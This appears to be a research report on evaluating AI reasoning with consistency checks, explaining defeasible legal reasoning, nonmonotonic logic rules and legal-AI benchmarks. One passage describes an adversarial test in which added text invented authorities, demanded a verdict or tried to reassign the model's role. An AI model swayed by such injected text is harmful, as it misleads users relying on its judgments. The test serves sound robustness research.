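# Telling AI reasoning errors apart from conclusions that new information properly overturns

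## What consistency checks assume, and why a sound conclusion can be withdrawn

A consistency check compares an AI system's answers to related inputs, instead of comparing one answer with a known truth. Evaluators use these checks when they have no answer key. The system may play or predict better than anyone who could mark its work, or competent people may disagree about the question, as in many legal disputes. The relation that a check requires between the answers is its invariant. When a model's answers break the invariant, the evaluator infers that the model has made a mistake somewhere, without knowing the right answers.

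The inference is sound only if the invariant is true, and in law and everyday reasoning many plausible invariants are false. People draw conclusions from the information they have and rightly withdraw them when they learn more. A model that does the same will change its answer between two related inputs. Such a change, called a reversal, may be an error or the correct response to the new information.

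### Comparing answers when the truth is unknown

The method predates language models. In 1998, T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output nobody can state in advance. The tester runs the program on related inputs and checks a relation between the outputs. For example, someone who does not know the square of a long number still knows that its negative must have the same square. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, stresses that this saves labour, because labelling millions of inputs by hand is often not feasible, whereas a relation, once written, applies to as many generated pairs as the tester wants to run.

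Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the idea a general form for AI systems whose answers people cannot verify. Let f be the model and x₁, …, xₙ some inputs. Each input has a true answer, y₁, …, yₙ, which exists although the evaluator does not know it. The evaluator chooses a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers, both simple enough for a person to verify, such that

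P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

The evaluator then searches for inputs that satisfy P but for which the model's answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) do not satisfy Q. Because the true answers satisfy Q, any such violation proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, but it does not show which one.

The check is valid only if the "implies" in that formula holds, which depends on the subject matter and not on the model. Chess provides an undisputed example. Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 positions from master-level games and mirrored each one, so that White received Black's arrangement of pieces and Black received White's, with the rest of the game state unchanged. Even a beginner could verify that the two boards are the same position in different colours and should get the same evaluation. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays at a superhuman level, scores positions from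 −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its scores for the two boards differed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of the pairs, so at least one evaluation was wrong in about 1,600 pairs.

A chess position contains everything that bears on the result, and mirroring it adds no information, so different evaluations of the two positions reveal an error. A legal or everyday question almost always leaves out something relevant, which a related question may supply. Different answers to such a pair therefore don't necessarily reveal an error.

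Passing a check is also much weaker evidence than failing one. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and scored consistency by how far the answers to a set of variant questions agreed, from 0 when all differed to 1 when all matched. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every variant scores 1.

### Conclusions that further information can overturn

Suppose a court has proof that a defendant killed someone, and no other relevant information. The killing supports the conclusion that the defendant is guilty. Then proof arrives that the defendant acted in self-defence. The killing no longer supports that conclusion, although it remains a proven fact and the court made no error when it first reasoned from the killing to guilt.

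This kind of reasoning is defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines it as reasoning whose argument is "rationally compelling but not deductively valid." The premises can be true and the conclusion false, but a person who has only those premises ought to accept the conclusion. A defeasible conclusion is therefore justified by the information at hand, but further information may properly overturn it.

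Deduction works differently. The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, in draft chapters on defeasible reasoning in law, puts the contrast in terms of sets of premises. An inference method is monotonic if every conclusion that follows from a set A also follows from any larger set B that contains A. In symbols, where ⊢ means "supports the conclusion":

if A ⊢ c and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ c.

Nonmonotonic reasoning lacks this guarantee, so adding premises can remove conclusions. The set {killing} supports guilt and the larger set {killing, self-defence} does not.

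The general rule behind the court's first step, "a person who kills another is presumably guilty", is a default, meaning that it supports a conclusion unless there is information to the contrary. An exception is a circumstance in which that conclusion does not hold. In the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980, a reasoner may draw a default's conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else the reasoner knows, including what other defaults have supplied. The court found guilt partly because the file contained no sign of self-defence, and a new document can remove that ground without contradicting anything already in the file.

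Information that removes the support for a conclusion is called a defeater, and the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. Suppose the only evidence that the defendant committed the killing is one eyewitness's identification. Testimony from a second witness that the defendant was in another town at the time is a rebutting defeater. The discovery that the first witness stood too far away to recognise a face is an undercutting defeater, because it casts doubt on the identification without giving any reason to think that someone else did it.

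Self-defence can work in either way, depending on how the legislator frames it. If the code has a separate rule that a person who acts in self-defence is not guilty, the defendant has an argument for the opposite conclusion, and it wins because the exception takes priority over the general rule. If the code instead provides that a killer is guilty unless the killing was in self-defence, the same fact only blocks the inference to guilt, and the acquittal comes from the presumption of innocence. The verdict is the same, but an evaluator should notice the difference, because many questions outside the criminal courts have no such presumption. After an undercutting defeater, the right answer to those questions may be "there is no longer reason to think so", and an evaluator who insists on a flat "no" is asking for more than the reasoning supports.

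The example simplifies the law of proof. E-Law Resources' *Public and Private Defences* explains that in England the prosecution must prove the force was unlawful, so the accused need not prove self-defence. In a test question about English law, the statement "the defendant did not prove self-defence" therefore does not rule the defence out. Defeaters can themselves be defeated, which restores the original conclusion. This is called reinstatement.

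Experiments suggest that people who know the law reason this way. Sartor describes experiments by Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff (2016), who gave lawyers and laypeople the rule that a person who kills should be punished for manslaughter and told them that Bert had killed someone. Most concluded that Bert should be punished, and most withdrew that conclusion when they learned that a psychological disorder had left him unable to control his actions. The lawyers were better than the laypeople at withdrawing conclusions when the law recognised the exception, so an evaluator who marked every withdrawal as an inconsistency would rank them below the laypeople.

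### A false rule about guilt

An evaluator might easily write a check requiring that a model which finds a defendant guilty on some facts also find the defendant guilty on those facts plus any others. In the scheme of Fluri and colleagues, P(x₁, x₂) holds when x₂ contains every fact in x₁ and possibly more, and Q(y₁, y₂) holds unless y₁ is "guilty" and y₂ is not. But P does not imply Q. If x₁ describes only a killing and x₂ adds that it was in self-defence, P holds, but the correct answers are "guilty" and "not guilty", so Q fails. The proof that a violation exposes an error requires Q to hold for the correct answers, so it does not apply here.

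The damage goes beyond a few unfair marks, as the four possible pairs of answers show.

| Answer on the killing alone | Answer on the killing in self-defence | Result of the check | Answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | Not guilty | Fail | None |
| Guilty | Guilty | Pass | The second |
| Not guilty | Not guilty | Pass | The first |
| Not guilty | Guilty | Pass | Both |

On this pair of inputs, only a model that answers both questions correctly fails the check. The fault lies in the check.

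Whether both answers in the table's first row are right depends on what the question asks. They are both right if it asks what conclusion the stated facts support, because each input then has its own correct answer. They cannot both be true if it asks what actually happened. If the defendant really did act in self-defence, the defendant was innocent all along, and the first answer, "guilty", was false from the start. That answer can still be well reasoned, since the conflict shows only that the early evidence was misleading. Evaluators who want to find reasoning errors should therefore ask what the stated facts support, and make that clear in the wording.

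Another reply tries to save the rule by rewriting the law. M. Gabriela Scataglini, in the University of Belgrade Faculty of Law's *Does logic have any relation to law? (Part II)* (2025), points out that most legal systems state the self-defence exception explicitly, so a jurist can include it in the legal rule: whoever kills other than in self-defence is to receive a sanction. The rewritten rule is deductive, so no further fact can overturn a conclusion that follows from it. This helps an evaluator to a limited extent. If both inputs state that the defendant did not act in self-defence, that exception can no longer justify a reversal.

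After the rewriting, however, the killing alone no longer supports any conclusion, because the rule also needs a premise about self-defence and the file contains nothing on it. Either someone supplies the premise or the court presumes it, and such a presumption is again a default. The method also works only for exceptions that somebody has listed. Scataglini notes that legal philosophers disagree about whether the law contains unstated exceptions and whether anyone could list them all in advance. Sartor doubts that the rewriting would be worth the trouble even for known exceptions, since every rule would have to include all its exceptions and the law could no longer give provisional answers while an inquiry continues.

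Courts also create exceptions as they decide cases, and describing how they do so requires two more terms, factor and precedent. A factor is a typical fact pattern that favours one side in a dispute. In the running example, the killing is a factor for the prosecution and self-defence is a factor for the defendant. A precedent is an earlier decision that guides later ones. Researchers who model precedent usually record each decided case as a set of factors and an outcome, and call the collection a case base.

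*Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2020) uses the same homicide to show what a case base adds. Its imaginary legal system presumes that nobody is guilty and has a single precedent, a killing that led to a conviction. A new defendant killed in self-defence. The method predicts "guilty", because self-defence has not yet affected the outcome of any decided case. If the court nevertheless acquits, the acquittal joins the case base, and the method then predicts "not guilty" for any defendant with the same two factors, killing and self-defence. The conclusion changes because the law has changed, even though the facts are the same, so an evaluator comparing two answers has to know that the model applied the same law to both.

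### The evaluator's two errors

An evaluator can misjudge a reversal by calling a proper withdrawal a mistake, as the false rule about guilt does, or by excusing a mistake as a proper withdrawal. Suppose a model switches from "guilty" to "not guilty" after learning that the defendant drives a blue car. Further facts can overturn a legal conclusion, but only if they include a defeater, and the colour of the car is not one. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark that reveals facts to a model one update at a time, sets a standard that covers both errors. An ideal reasoner revises its conclusion exactly when new evidence changes what the premises support, and keeps it when the update is irrelevant.

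An evaluator who bans every reversal will constantly flag conclusions that were properly withdrawn, while one who lets any added fact excuse a reversal will never catch a reasoning error. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same trade-off in software testing, where a relation that is too strong raises false alarms and one that is too weak misses real failures. One way to limit both errors is to check only additions whose effect is clear beforehand, as Fluri and colleagues did when they tested bail decisions by making a suspect's criminal record worse.

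False alarms are common even in testing that doesn't consider defeasibility. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, examined 937 of the reported violations by hand, and found that about 62% were real. Many of the others came from language problems, such as a paraphrase that changed the meaning or scoring software that treated two acceptable answers as different. Defeasible reasoning adds false alarms that better paraphrasing will not fix, because the invariant can be false even when the second input expresses exactly what the evaluator intended.

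Repetition doesn't separate real errors from false alarms either. In the full study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni reran the failing tests nine more times. They found that 21% of the real violations and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs. The similarity surprised the researchers, but we should expect something like it in the homicide case, because a model that understands self-defence will break the false rule about guilt every time.

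The first error does more harm if developers train on the results. *ArgGYM* (2026), another benchmark for defeasible reasoning, observes that recent progress in language models has come partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and formal logic, where software can verify the answers. A developer who extended that method to legal questions and scored answers by the false rule would reward the model for ignoring evidence of innocence.

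## Sorting the change between two inputs before predicting its effect

Before running any model, an evaluator who writes a consistency check has to work out how the difference between the two inputs affects the right answer. A change of answer is required if the difference makes the original answer wrong, as when the first input describes a proven killing and the second adds proof of self-defence. It is forbidden if the difference gives no reason to answer differently, as when the second input only restates the first. It is permitted if a competent reasoner could either change the answer or keep it.

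The label depends on the question and the governing law as well as on the edit. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) summarises how Chinese law punishes the sale of methamphetamine. Selling less than 10 grams, without serious circumstances, carries at most three years in prison, while selling 10 to 50 grams carries at least seven. If a question asks which of these ranges applies, raising the quantity from 8 grams to 12 requires the answer to change, and raising it from 2 grams to 5 forbids a change. If the question asks for the number of months instead, the second increase permits a change, because a judge may give a longer sentence for 5 grams or the same sentence for both amounts.

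When new information must not change the answer, the evaluator can test the model without an answer key. When the answer must change, the evaluator should record what the second answer ought to be, not just that it should differ. For example, a model that wrongly acquits on the killing alone is still correct to answer "not guilty" once self-defence is added. When the answer may change but doesn't have to, the evaluator can leave the pair out or check something weaker, such as that the sentence for 5 grams is no shorter than the sentence for 2.

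### What decides the label

| Kind of change | Usual label | What would alter the label |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Forbidden | The new words add or drop a fact that the rule depends on |
| Reordering | Forbidden | The order tells the reader which event came first |
| Irrelevant addition | Forbidden | The added fact is evidence on a disputed point |
| Extra-legal attribute, such as wealth | Forbidden | A rule for this offence or penalty uses the attribute |
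| Changed element of the offence | Required | The new fact falls on the same side of the legal line |
| New exception | Required | The input raises the exception without establishing it, or another fact defeats it |
| Different governing rule | Required | Both rules give the same result on these facts |

To settle most of these cases, the evaluator lists the conditions of the governing rule, including its recognised exceptions, and marks each one as established, ruled out or left open in each input. If the marks match, a change of answer is forbidden. If they differ, the evaluator applies the rule to both sets of marks and checks whether the results differ. When an input raises a condition but does not settle it, as with a defendant's bare claim of self-defence, the evaluator needs a further premise about who has to prove it. Without that premise, the change is only permitted.

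The marks have to cover the evidence as well as the rule. The colour of a defendant's car has no bearing on a homicide charge unless there is evidence linking the two, such as a witness who reports that the killer drove off in a red car. Order can also matter in ways that are easy to overlook. "She drank two glasses of wine and drove home" describes a possible offence, but it no longer does if the two actions are swapped.

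A change of governing rule is easy to confuse with a mere mention of another rule. Chen and colleagues class invented authorities and misleading references to inapplicable statutes as changes that should not affect the answer. That is correct if the model's task is to apply the law in force. If the task is instead to apply the law as given in the input, an invented statute becomes the governing rule, and the same edit may require a different answer. The instructions therefore need to specify the source of the law and the relevant date, because legislatures repeal rules and courts overrule them.

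### Paraphrases that alter a legal element

Consider two descriptions of one event:

- Lee carried a parcel across the border for a friend. The parcel contained heroin.
- Lee smuggled heroin across the border for a friend.

A person or program asked to shorten the first description could easily produce the second. But "smuggled" implies that Lee knew what was in the parcel, and the first description leaves that open. If the offence requires knowledge and the prosecution has to prove it, the correct answer is "not guilty" for the first description and "guilty" for the second. The evaluator has misclassified a required change as a rewording, so a model that notices the difference will fail the check.

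Language models make this kind of substitution themselves. Chen and colleagues give an example from LexGuard, their legal reasoning system, in which a man sold two grams of methamphetamine. According to the judgment as they reproduce it, he had earlier been through administrative detention and compulsory detoxification, and he confessed after the police arrested him. One of LexGuard's language-model agents restated this as "previously convicted multiple times for similar crimes within 5 years" and wrote that he had surrendered at the police station. The article on repeat offenders imposes a heavier punishment on people with an earlier prison sentence, which administrative detention is not, and a voluntary surrender can lead to a lighter punishment. LexGuard then applied the article on repeat offenders and credited the man with a surrender. Its logical checker approved both steps because it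 received only the altered facts, not the original wording.

Evaluators often use language models to generate paraphrases in bulk, so they should expect the same slips in their test pairs. They can guard against these by having someone mark the conditions in each version without seeing the other, and keeping the pair only if the marked conditions match.

The wording of a rule needs the same care. In a review of Luis Duarte d'Almeida's *Allowing for Exceptions*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer compares two signs. "Keep off the grass" suggests that people may walk wherever no sign forbids it. "You are not authorized to walk on the grass", which Schauer remembers from the army, suggests that they need permission to walk anywhere. Both signs prohibit walking on the grass, but they imply different answers about whether a visitor may use the gravel path beside it.

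### Attributes that should make no difference

The largest test of extra-legal attributes so far is *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025). They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and a list of 65 attributes, including the defendant's wealth and sex, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each attribute, they found the sentence in the text that conveyed it and swapped in alternatives, leaving the rest unchanged. This produced 177,100 versions of the facts, which they gave to 16 language models for sentencing.

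The researchers built the labelling into the study's design by removing crimes for which an attribute has legal weight. When they varied the defendant's occupation, for instance, they excluded bribery, because taking bribes can be a different offence for an official. Other legal systems would need other exclusions. For example, wealth should not affect a prison term, but some countries set fines according to income.

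With the models' randomness set to its minimum, changing an attribute altered the sentence in more than 15% of the judgments on average. (Hu and colleagues also give the figure as around 18%.) Some or all of these changes could have been random, since a model can answer an identical prompt differently on a second run. The researchers therefore used a regression that compares versions of the same judgment to estimate whether a given attribute consistently raises or lowers sentences. In 14 of the 15 models in this analysis, more attributes had a significant effect than chance would produce. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one.

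The effects often ran in the same direction as those researchers have found in human courts. Where the defendant's sex mattered, women generally received lighter sentences, and where household registration mattered, rural defendants tended to receive heavier ones. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately also showed more bias. Scoring models against real sentences would therefore reward some changes that the law forbids. A consistency check catches those changes without an answer key. Most of the models were small or mid-sized and had no reasoning mode, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest current systems.

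### Testing for stability and revision together

A model that ignored its input would pass every test that requires its answer to stay the same, so Chen and colleagues also test changes that should alter the outcome. These are changes to the elements of an offence, the defendant's mental state, exceptions and other legal conditions, and facts that separate similar offences such as theft and fraud. The changes that should not alter the outcome involve extra-legal attributes, restatements, misleading law, immaterial facts and pressure to reach a particular verdict. Chen and colleagues have no third category for changes that may alter the outcome but need not, so they have to put such pairs in one of these two groups.

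Their controlled set contains 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases, averaging about 135 Chinese characters, which they built from templates for crimes such as bribery and drug dealing. Each pair records the edits, the articles of the criminal code that apply before and after, and whether the two lists should differ. The model must name the applicable articles.

The paper defines two measures. Let f be the model, x the original case and τ(x) the edited case. E stands for the average over all pairs, and I{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false. For changes that should not matter, the measure is invariance:

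Inv(f) = E[ I{ f(x) = f(τ(x)) } ].

For changes that should matter, it is change alignment:

Align(f) = E[ I{ f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x) } ].

Invariance is a suitable measure when the answer should stay the same. The alignment formula has a serious defect because it counts any change of answer as a success. Suppose an edit adds violence to a theft, so that the correct offence becomes robbery. A model that changes its answer from theft to fraud scores 1. A model that answers "robbery" both times scores 0, although its second answer is right. Random guessing among many offences would score close to 1.

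The formula is also weaker than the requirement Chen and colleagues state just before it, that the model's new answer should equal the new correct answer, y_τ. A measure of that requirement would be E[ I{ f(τ(x)) = y_τ } ]. Their appendix indicates that they scored the experiment roughly this way, comparing each prediction with the correct articles for the edited case and defining change alignment as the average score on pairs whose articles should change. The published results therefore do not reward changes in the wrong direction, but they do not isolate revision either, since a model that gives the edited case's articles for both versions gets full credit. To test revision, an evaluator has to require the correct answer before the edit as well as after it.

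The experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2, prompted directly, with LexGuard, which uses GPT-5.2 as a component. In LexGuard, one agent reads the case as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer, and both extract facts and propose articles of law. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then tests those facts against statutes that the researchers translated into formal conditions. None of the conditions include extra-legal attributes, so these attributes can affect the result only through the agents.

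| Measure (0 to 1) | GPT-5.2 | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score where the articles should change | 0.743 | 0.835 |
| Exactly the right articles after such a change | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Same answer after added text that should change nothing | 0.057 | 0.260 |
| Correct answers that the added text turned wrong | 0.563 | 0.499 |

Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt that told GPT-5.2 to compare the two versions and ask whether the edit altered a legally material condition. The share of exactly right answers rose only from 0.691 to 0.708, which suggests that asking a model to sort the change itself can't replace a separate check.

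The very low figure of 0.057 comes from a narrow test in which the added text was an attack on the model: an invented authority, a demand for a particular verdict, an attempt to reassign the model's role or an imitation of the output format. It is therefore weak evidence about the effect of ordinary paraphrases. The cases also had four or five applicable articles on average, and adding or dropping just one was enough to change the answer. In a breakdown by type of attack, LexGuard's full list was correct in only 5% to 11% of cases even before the attack, so most of the answers it kept were wrong.

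Another breakdown, covering 296 edits, raises doubts about the labels. Among edits filed under "expression", 41.5% are labeled as changing the applicable articles, as are 55.2% of those filed under "noise". This may be partly because a single entry can combine several edits. In one bribery case, the researchers added an intermediary, a purpose for the bribe and a voluntary surrender, and labeled the combination as a change. If a model gets the articles wrong, nobody can tell which edit it mishandled. Each pair should contain one edit, and someone should work out the label for that pair rather than copy it from the category.

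### Rules with open and closed lists of exceptions

The condition-marking procedure assumes that the evaluator can list a rule's exceptions. Legal philosophers dispute whether a complete list exists, and the answer affects the labels.

Schauer's review compares two cases under a sign that limits speed to 20 miles per hour. A person running on foot does not break the rule, because it covers only vehicles. The rule does cover a driver who speeds while taking a gravely wounded person to hospital, and the driver escapes it only if something more important overrides it. Changing "driver" to "runner" alters an element of the offence, so the answer must change in any legal system. Adding the wounded passenger must change the answer only if the law recognises an exception for emergencies. If the rule lists no such exception, whether the answer should change depends on whether the decision-maker may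 create one.

H.L.A. Hart, the English legal philosopher who brought the word "defeasible" into legal theory, thought that rules are open in this way. In an early essay that Sartor quotes, Hart observed that a student who knows the positive conditions for a valid contract must still learn what can follow the word "unless". In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart went further and argued that a rule can have exceptions "incapable of exhaustive statement" and still be a rule. Hart's example is a promise to visit a friend, which a person may break to look after someone dangerously ill. Nobody could list in advance everything that would excuse breaking a promise, yet promises are still binding when no such excuse applies. Holton (2010) points out in *The Exception Proves the Rule* that this is a moral rule, and that what holds for morality may not hold for law.

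Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, accepts the early point about contracts as "almost certainly sound" but rejects the later one as a claim about all law. The test case is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart's critic Lon Fuller objected by asking whether the rule keeps out a working military truck that a group of patriots want to mount as a war memorial. A common-law judge, working with rules made by courts, would probably add an exception for memorials. But a legal system may decline to give judges, officials and police officers that power because they may misjudge the best outcome. It then accepts that following the rule will occasionally produce a bad result. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, concludes that defeasibility is a contingent feature of certain rules in certain legal systems.

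The essays in *Legal Defeasibility*, which Ferrer Beltrán and Ratti introduce, show that scholars are still far from agreement. Sartor argues that defeasibility is essential to legal reasoning because legal concepts have to cover cases too diverse for any definition to anticipate. José Juan Moreso argues that people today would consider a completely rigid system badly designed. Even if both are right about law in general, a legislature can still close the exceptions to a particular rule, and one closed rule is enough for a consistency check. The contributors also disagree about actual practice. Richard Tur collects examples of common-law courts treating rules as open, while Jonathan Nash finds that American courts mostly do not.

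Schauer's position is useful to an evaluator because it replaces a question about the nature of law with one that research can answer, which is how the institutions that apply this rule treat it. The rule's wording is only partial evidence of that. Sartor describes the American case of Monge (1974), which concerned the principle that either side could end an open-ended employment contract "for any reason or no reason at all". That wording seems to leave no room for exceptions, yet the court held that a dismissal out of malice or retaliation was a breach of contract. The evaluator should therefore look for decisions in which a court faced a sympathetic case outside the listed exceptions, and check whether it added a new one. The decision-maker in the test question also matters, because a park attendant may have no power to add exceptions even where an appeal court can. If the evidence is mixed,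 the evaluator can label the change permitted, or state in the prompt that the listed exceptions are the only ones and that the decision-maker may not add to them.

A rule can have unlisted exceptions without every reversal being justified. Holton notes that "keep your promises unless there is reason not to" would be trivial, and proposes a stricter reading, worked out first for moral rules. On this reading, a rule holds unless some other true principle, applied to the fuller facts, leads to an incompatible verdict. An unlisted exception therefore needs both a new fact and a principle that makes that fact relevant. Having to care for a dangerously ill person meets both conditions, but the colour of the promisor's coat fails the second because no such principle makes it relevant.

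With a closed list, the evaluator can use the strict monotonic check that failed for homicide. Let E₁, …, Eₘ be the conditions of a rule, X₁, …, Xₖ its complete list of exceptions and c its conclusion. The rule is then

E₁ ∧ … ∧ Eₘ ∧ ¬X₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Xₖ → c,

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If the first input establishes every condition and rules out every exception, c follows deductively, and no addition consistent with the input can remove it. If the input merely fails to mention an exception, the conclusion is still a default, but the evaluator can forbid a change as long as the addition neither establishes an exception nor casts doubt on a condition.

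Suppose the park's rule bans all vehicles except ambulances and lets nobody make other exceptions, and the input states that a truck, which is not an ambulance, entered the park. A model that answers "prohibited" and then changes its answer to "allowed" when the input adds that the truck is a war memorial has made a mistake, even if an exception for memorials would be reasonable. LexGuard's formal statutes are closed in the same way, with a finite list of exceptions for each clause, and Chen and colleagues leave case law to future work.

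Even when the input rules out further exceptions, new information can still undermine the evidence. If the input reports only that a witness saw a truck enter the park, learning that the witness was looking at a different park properly removes the conclusion. For a strict check, the input has to state the facts as established.

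## Choosing logical and probabilistic rules that allow for exceptions

An evaluator who can list the conditions of a legal rule can work out, for each pair, whether the answer may change. Many everyday questions have no such list, so invariants that apply to any subject would help. Defeasible conclusions violate the simplest one, monotony, which requires a conclusion to survive any addition to the premises. Logicians have proposed several weaker rules, and probability theory supplies others for models that give numerical answers.

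### Six rules for reasoning with defaults

The standard list of rules comes from Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990). They observed that researchers had described nonmonotonic reasoning almost entirely by the property it lacks, and they looked for properties it has. Their basic statement, A ⊢ B, means "if A, normally B". The table gives their six rules, with tests about Fireball, a racehorse from their examples. The symbol ∨ means "or".

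| Rule | In symbols | In words | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A ⊢ A | Stated facts are among the conclusions | "The forecast is for rain and the ground is soft." Is the forecast for rain? Is the ground soft? A "no" to either fails. |
| Left logical equivalence | If A and B are logically equivalent and A ⊢ C, then B ⊢ C | Two statements of the same facts support the same conclusions | "Fireball is the youngest horse in the race." "Every other horse in the race is older than Fireball." Will Fireball win? Different answers fail. |
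| Right weakening | If A ⊢ B and B logically implies C, then A ⊢ C | Accepting a conclusion means accepting what it logically implies | On the same facts, will Fireball finish first? Will Fireball finish in the first three? "Yes" followed by "no" fails. |
| Cut | If A ⊢ B and A ∧ B ⊢ C, then A ⊢ C | A conclusion can serve as a step towards further conclusions | The model infers rain from the forecast, and a win for Fireball from the forecast plus rain. On the forecast alone, will Fireball win? "No" fails. |
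| Cautious monotony | If A ⊢ B and A ⊢ C, then A ∧ B ⊢ C | Confirming one conclusion does not remove another | The model infers both rain and a win for Fireball from the forecast. Given the forecast and rain, will Fireball win? "No" fails. |
| Or | If A ⊢ C and B ⊢ C, then A ∨ B ⊢ C | A conclusion that two facts each support also follows from "one or the other" | The model expects Fireball to win if Ann rides, and also if Bob rides. "Either Ann or Bob will ride." Will Fireball win? "No" fails. |

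The tests for cut, cautious monotony and "or" start from the model's own answers. Nobody has to know whether the forecast makes rain likely, because the rule constrains the last answer only if the model has answered "yes" to the earlier questions. Answering "cannot tell" to the last question also fails these tests, because the rules require the model to draw the conclusion. However, the tests will rarely apply to a model that rarely answers "yes" to the earlier questions.

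Kraus and colleagues justify the rules partly by a picture of how people use the word "normally", in which every possible situation is ordered from more to less normal. A ⊢ C holds if C is true in all the most normal situations in which A is true. Suppose that in the most normal situations with this forecast, it rains and Fireball wins. Adding "it rains" excludes only less normal situations, so Fireball still wins in the most normal ones, as cautious monotony requires. Adding "Fireball is lame" excludes all of the most normal situations, so the reasoner has to consider less normal ones, where Fireball may lose, and monotony fails. Kraus and colleagues proved that a set of "if A, normally B" statements obeys all six rules exactly when some ordering of this kind generates it.

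A question can be worded so that these rules don't apply to it. Kraus and colleagues note that the rule for "or" fails if A ⊢ C means "if A is all I know, it is sensible to suppose C". Suppose a file on a road accident states that the driver had alcohol in the blood, or states that the driver had none. In either case, a reader can infer that someone tested the driver, because somebody knew the result. But a file stating only that the driver either had or did not have alcohol in the blood gives no reason to think that anyone ran a test, because it doesn't indicate that anyone knew the result. Kraus and colleagues reply that the premises should then mention this knowledge explicitly. An evaluator can do the same, or avoid "or" where it matters how a fact became known.

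Other violations of the "or" rule do look like defects in the reasoner. In Reiter's default logic, someone who knows that Smith is either Amish or Quaker, and that members of both groups are normally pacifists, cannot conclude that Smith is a pacifist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a serious limitation of the system.

### Transitivity and contraposition

Two more rules, transitivity and contraposition, are valid in deduction but fail for defaults. An evaluator might still include them because they look harmless. Transitivity is the rule that if A ⊢ B and B ⊢ C, then A ⊢ C. Contraposition is the rule that if A ⊢ B, then ¬B ⊢ ¬A.

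The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Judea Pearl's counterexample to transitivity. If the sprinkler is on, the pavement is normally wet, and if the pavement is wet, it has normally been raining, but nobody should infer rain from the sprinkler being on. Contraposition can fail too. A person who has died was normally not murdered, but it doesn't follow that a person who was murdered has normally not died.

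Kraus and colleagues show that each of these rules, combined with some of the basic six, restores full monotony. An example for transitivity starts with the default that a person who has killed is normally guilty. Killing in self-defence logically implies killing, so reflexivity and right weakening give "killed in self-defence" ⊢ "killed". Transitivity combines this with the default to give "killed in self-defence" ⊢ "guilty", the false rule about guilt from the beginning of this report.

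Contraposition and right weakening together lead to the same conclusion in three steps. Contraposing "killers are normally guilty" gives "people who are not guilty have normally not killed". Right weakening then gives "people who are not guilty have normally not killed in self-defence". Contraposing again gives "people who killed in self-defence are normally guilty". The first two results are true, but the last is false.

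As the example suggests, contraposition often leads to a true conclusion. If penguins are birds that normally don't fly, while birds normally do, the six rules imply that things that fly are normally not penguins. It is not a mistake for a model to reason this way, or to decline to when the six rules don't support the conclusion. For chains of defaults, the evaluator can use cut, which requires the first two statements in the chain to support the conclusion together. Cut doesn't lead from the sprinkler to rain, because "the sprinkler is on and the pavement is wet" does not support rain.

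### Rational monotony and irrelevant facts

The six rules do not imply that a conclusion still holds after an irrelevant fact is added. For example, "birds normally fly" is not enough to derive "birds seen on a Tuesday normally fly" under these rules. A consistency check based on them may therefore miss the error when a model withdraws a finding of guilt on learning that the defendant drives a blue car.

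Rational monotony fills the gap. Under this rule, if A ⊢ C and A does not support ¬B, then A ∧ B ⊢ C, so new information can remove a conclusion only if the reasoner had expected that information to be false. An evaluator can test this by asking a model whether the defendant in a killing is guilty and whether the defendant's car is blue. If the model answers "guilty" and "cannot tell", then to follow the rule it must keep the verdict when the case file adds that the car is blue.

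Kraus and colleagues defend rational monotony with an example about a party. If you expect the party to be great, but wouldn't if you knew Peter was coming, then you should expect Peter to stay away, since otherwise your confidence in the party has no basis. Lehmann and Magidor's *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992) builds on this rule with a method called rational closure. It extends any finite set of defaults to a full set of conclusions that obeys rational monotony, and it handles irrelevant facts the way most people would want.

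The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected to rational monotony with an example about composers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony* sets out. We start by believing that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. Then we learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. Since we may have been wrong about either man, we give up both beliefs, but we still think that Satie is French. Verdi might now be French too, so we no longer rule out that he and Satie are compatriots. If we then learn that they are compatriots, rational monotony requires us to keep believing that Satie is French. Yet all three could be Italian, and Stalnaker holds that we should suspend judgement. A defender can answer that "all French" corrects only one of our original beliefs, while "all Italian" corrects two. The dispute is then about whether a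 reasoner should count mistakes like this, which the example doesn't settle.

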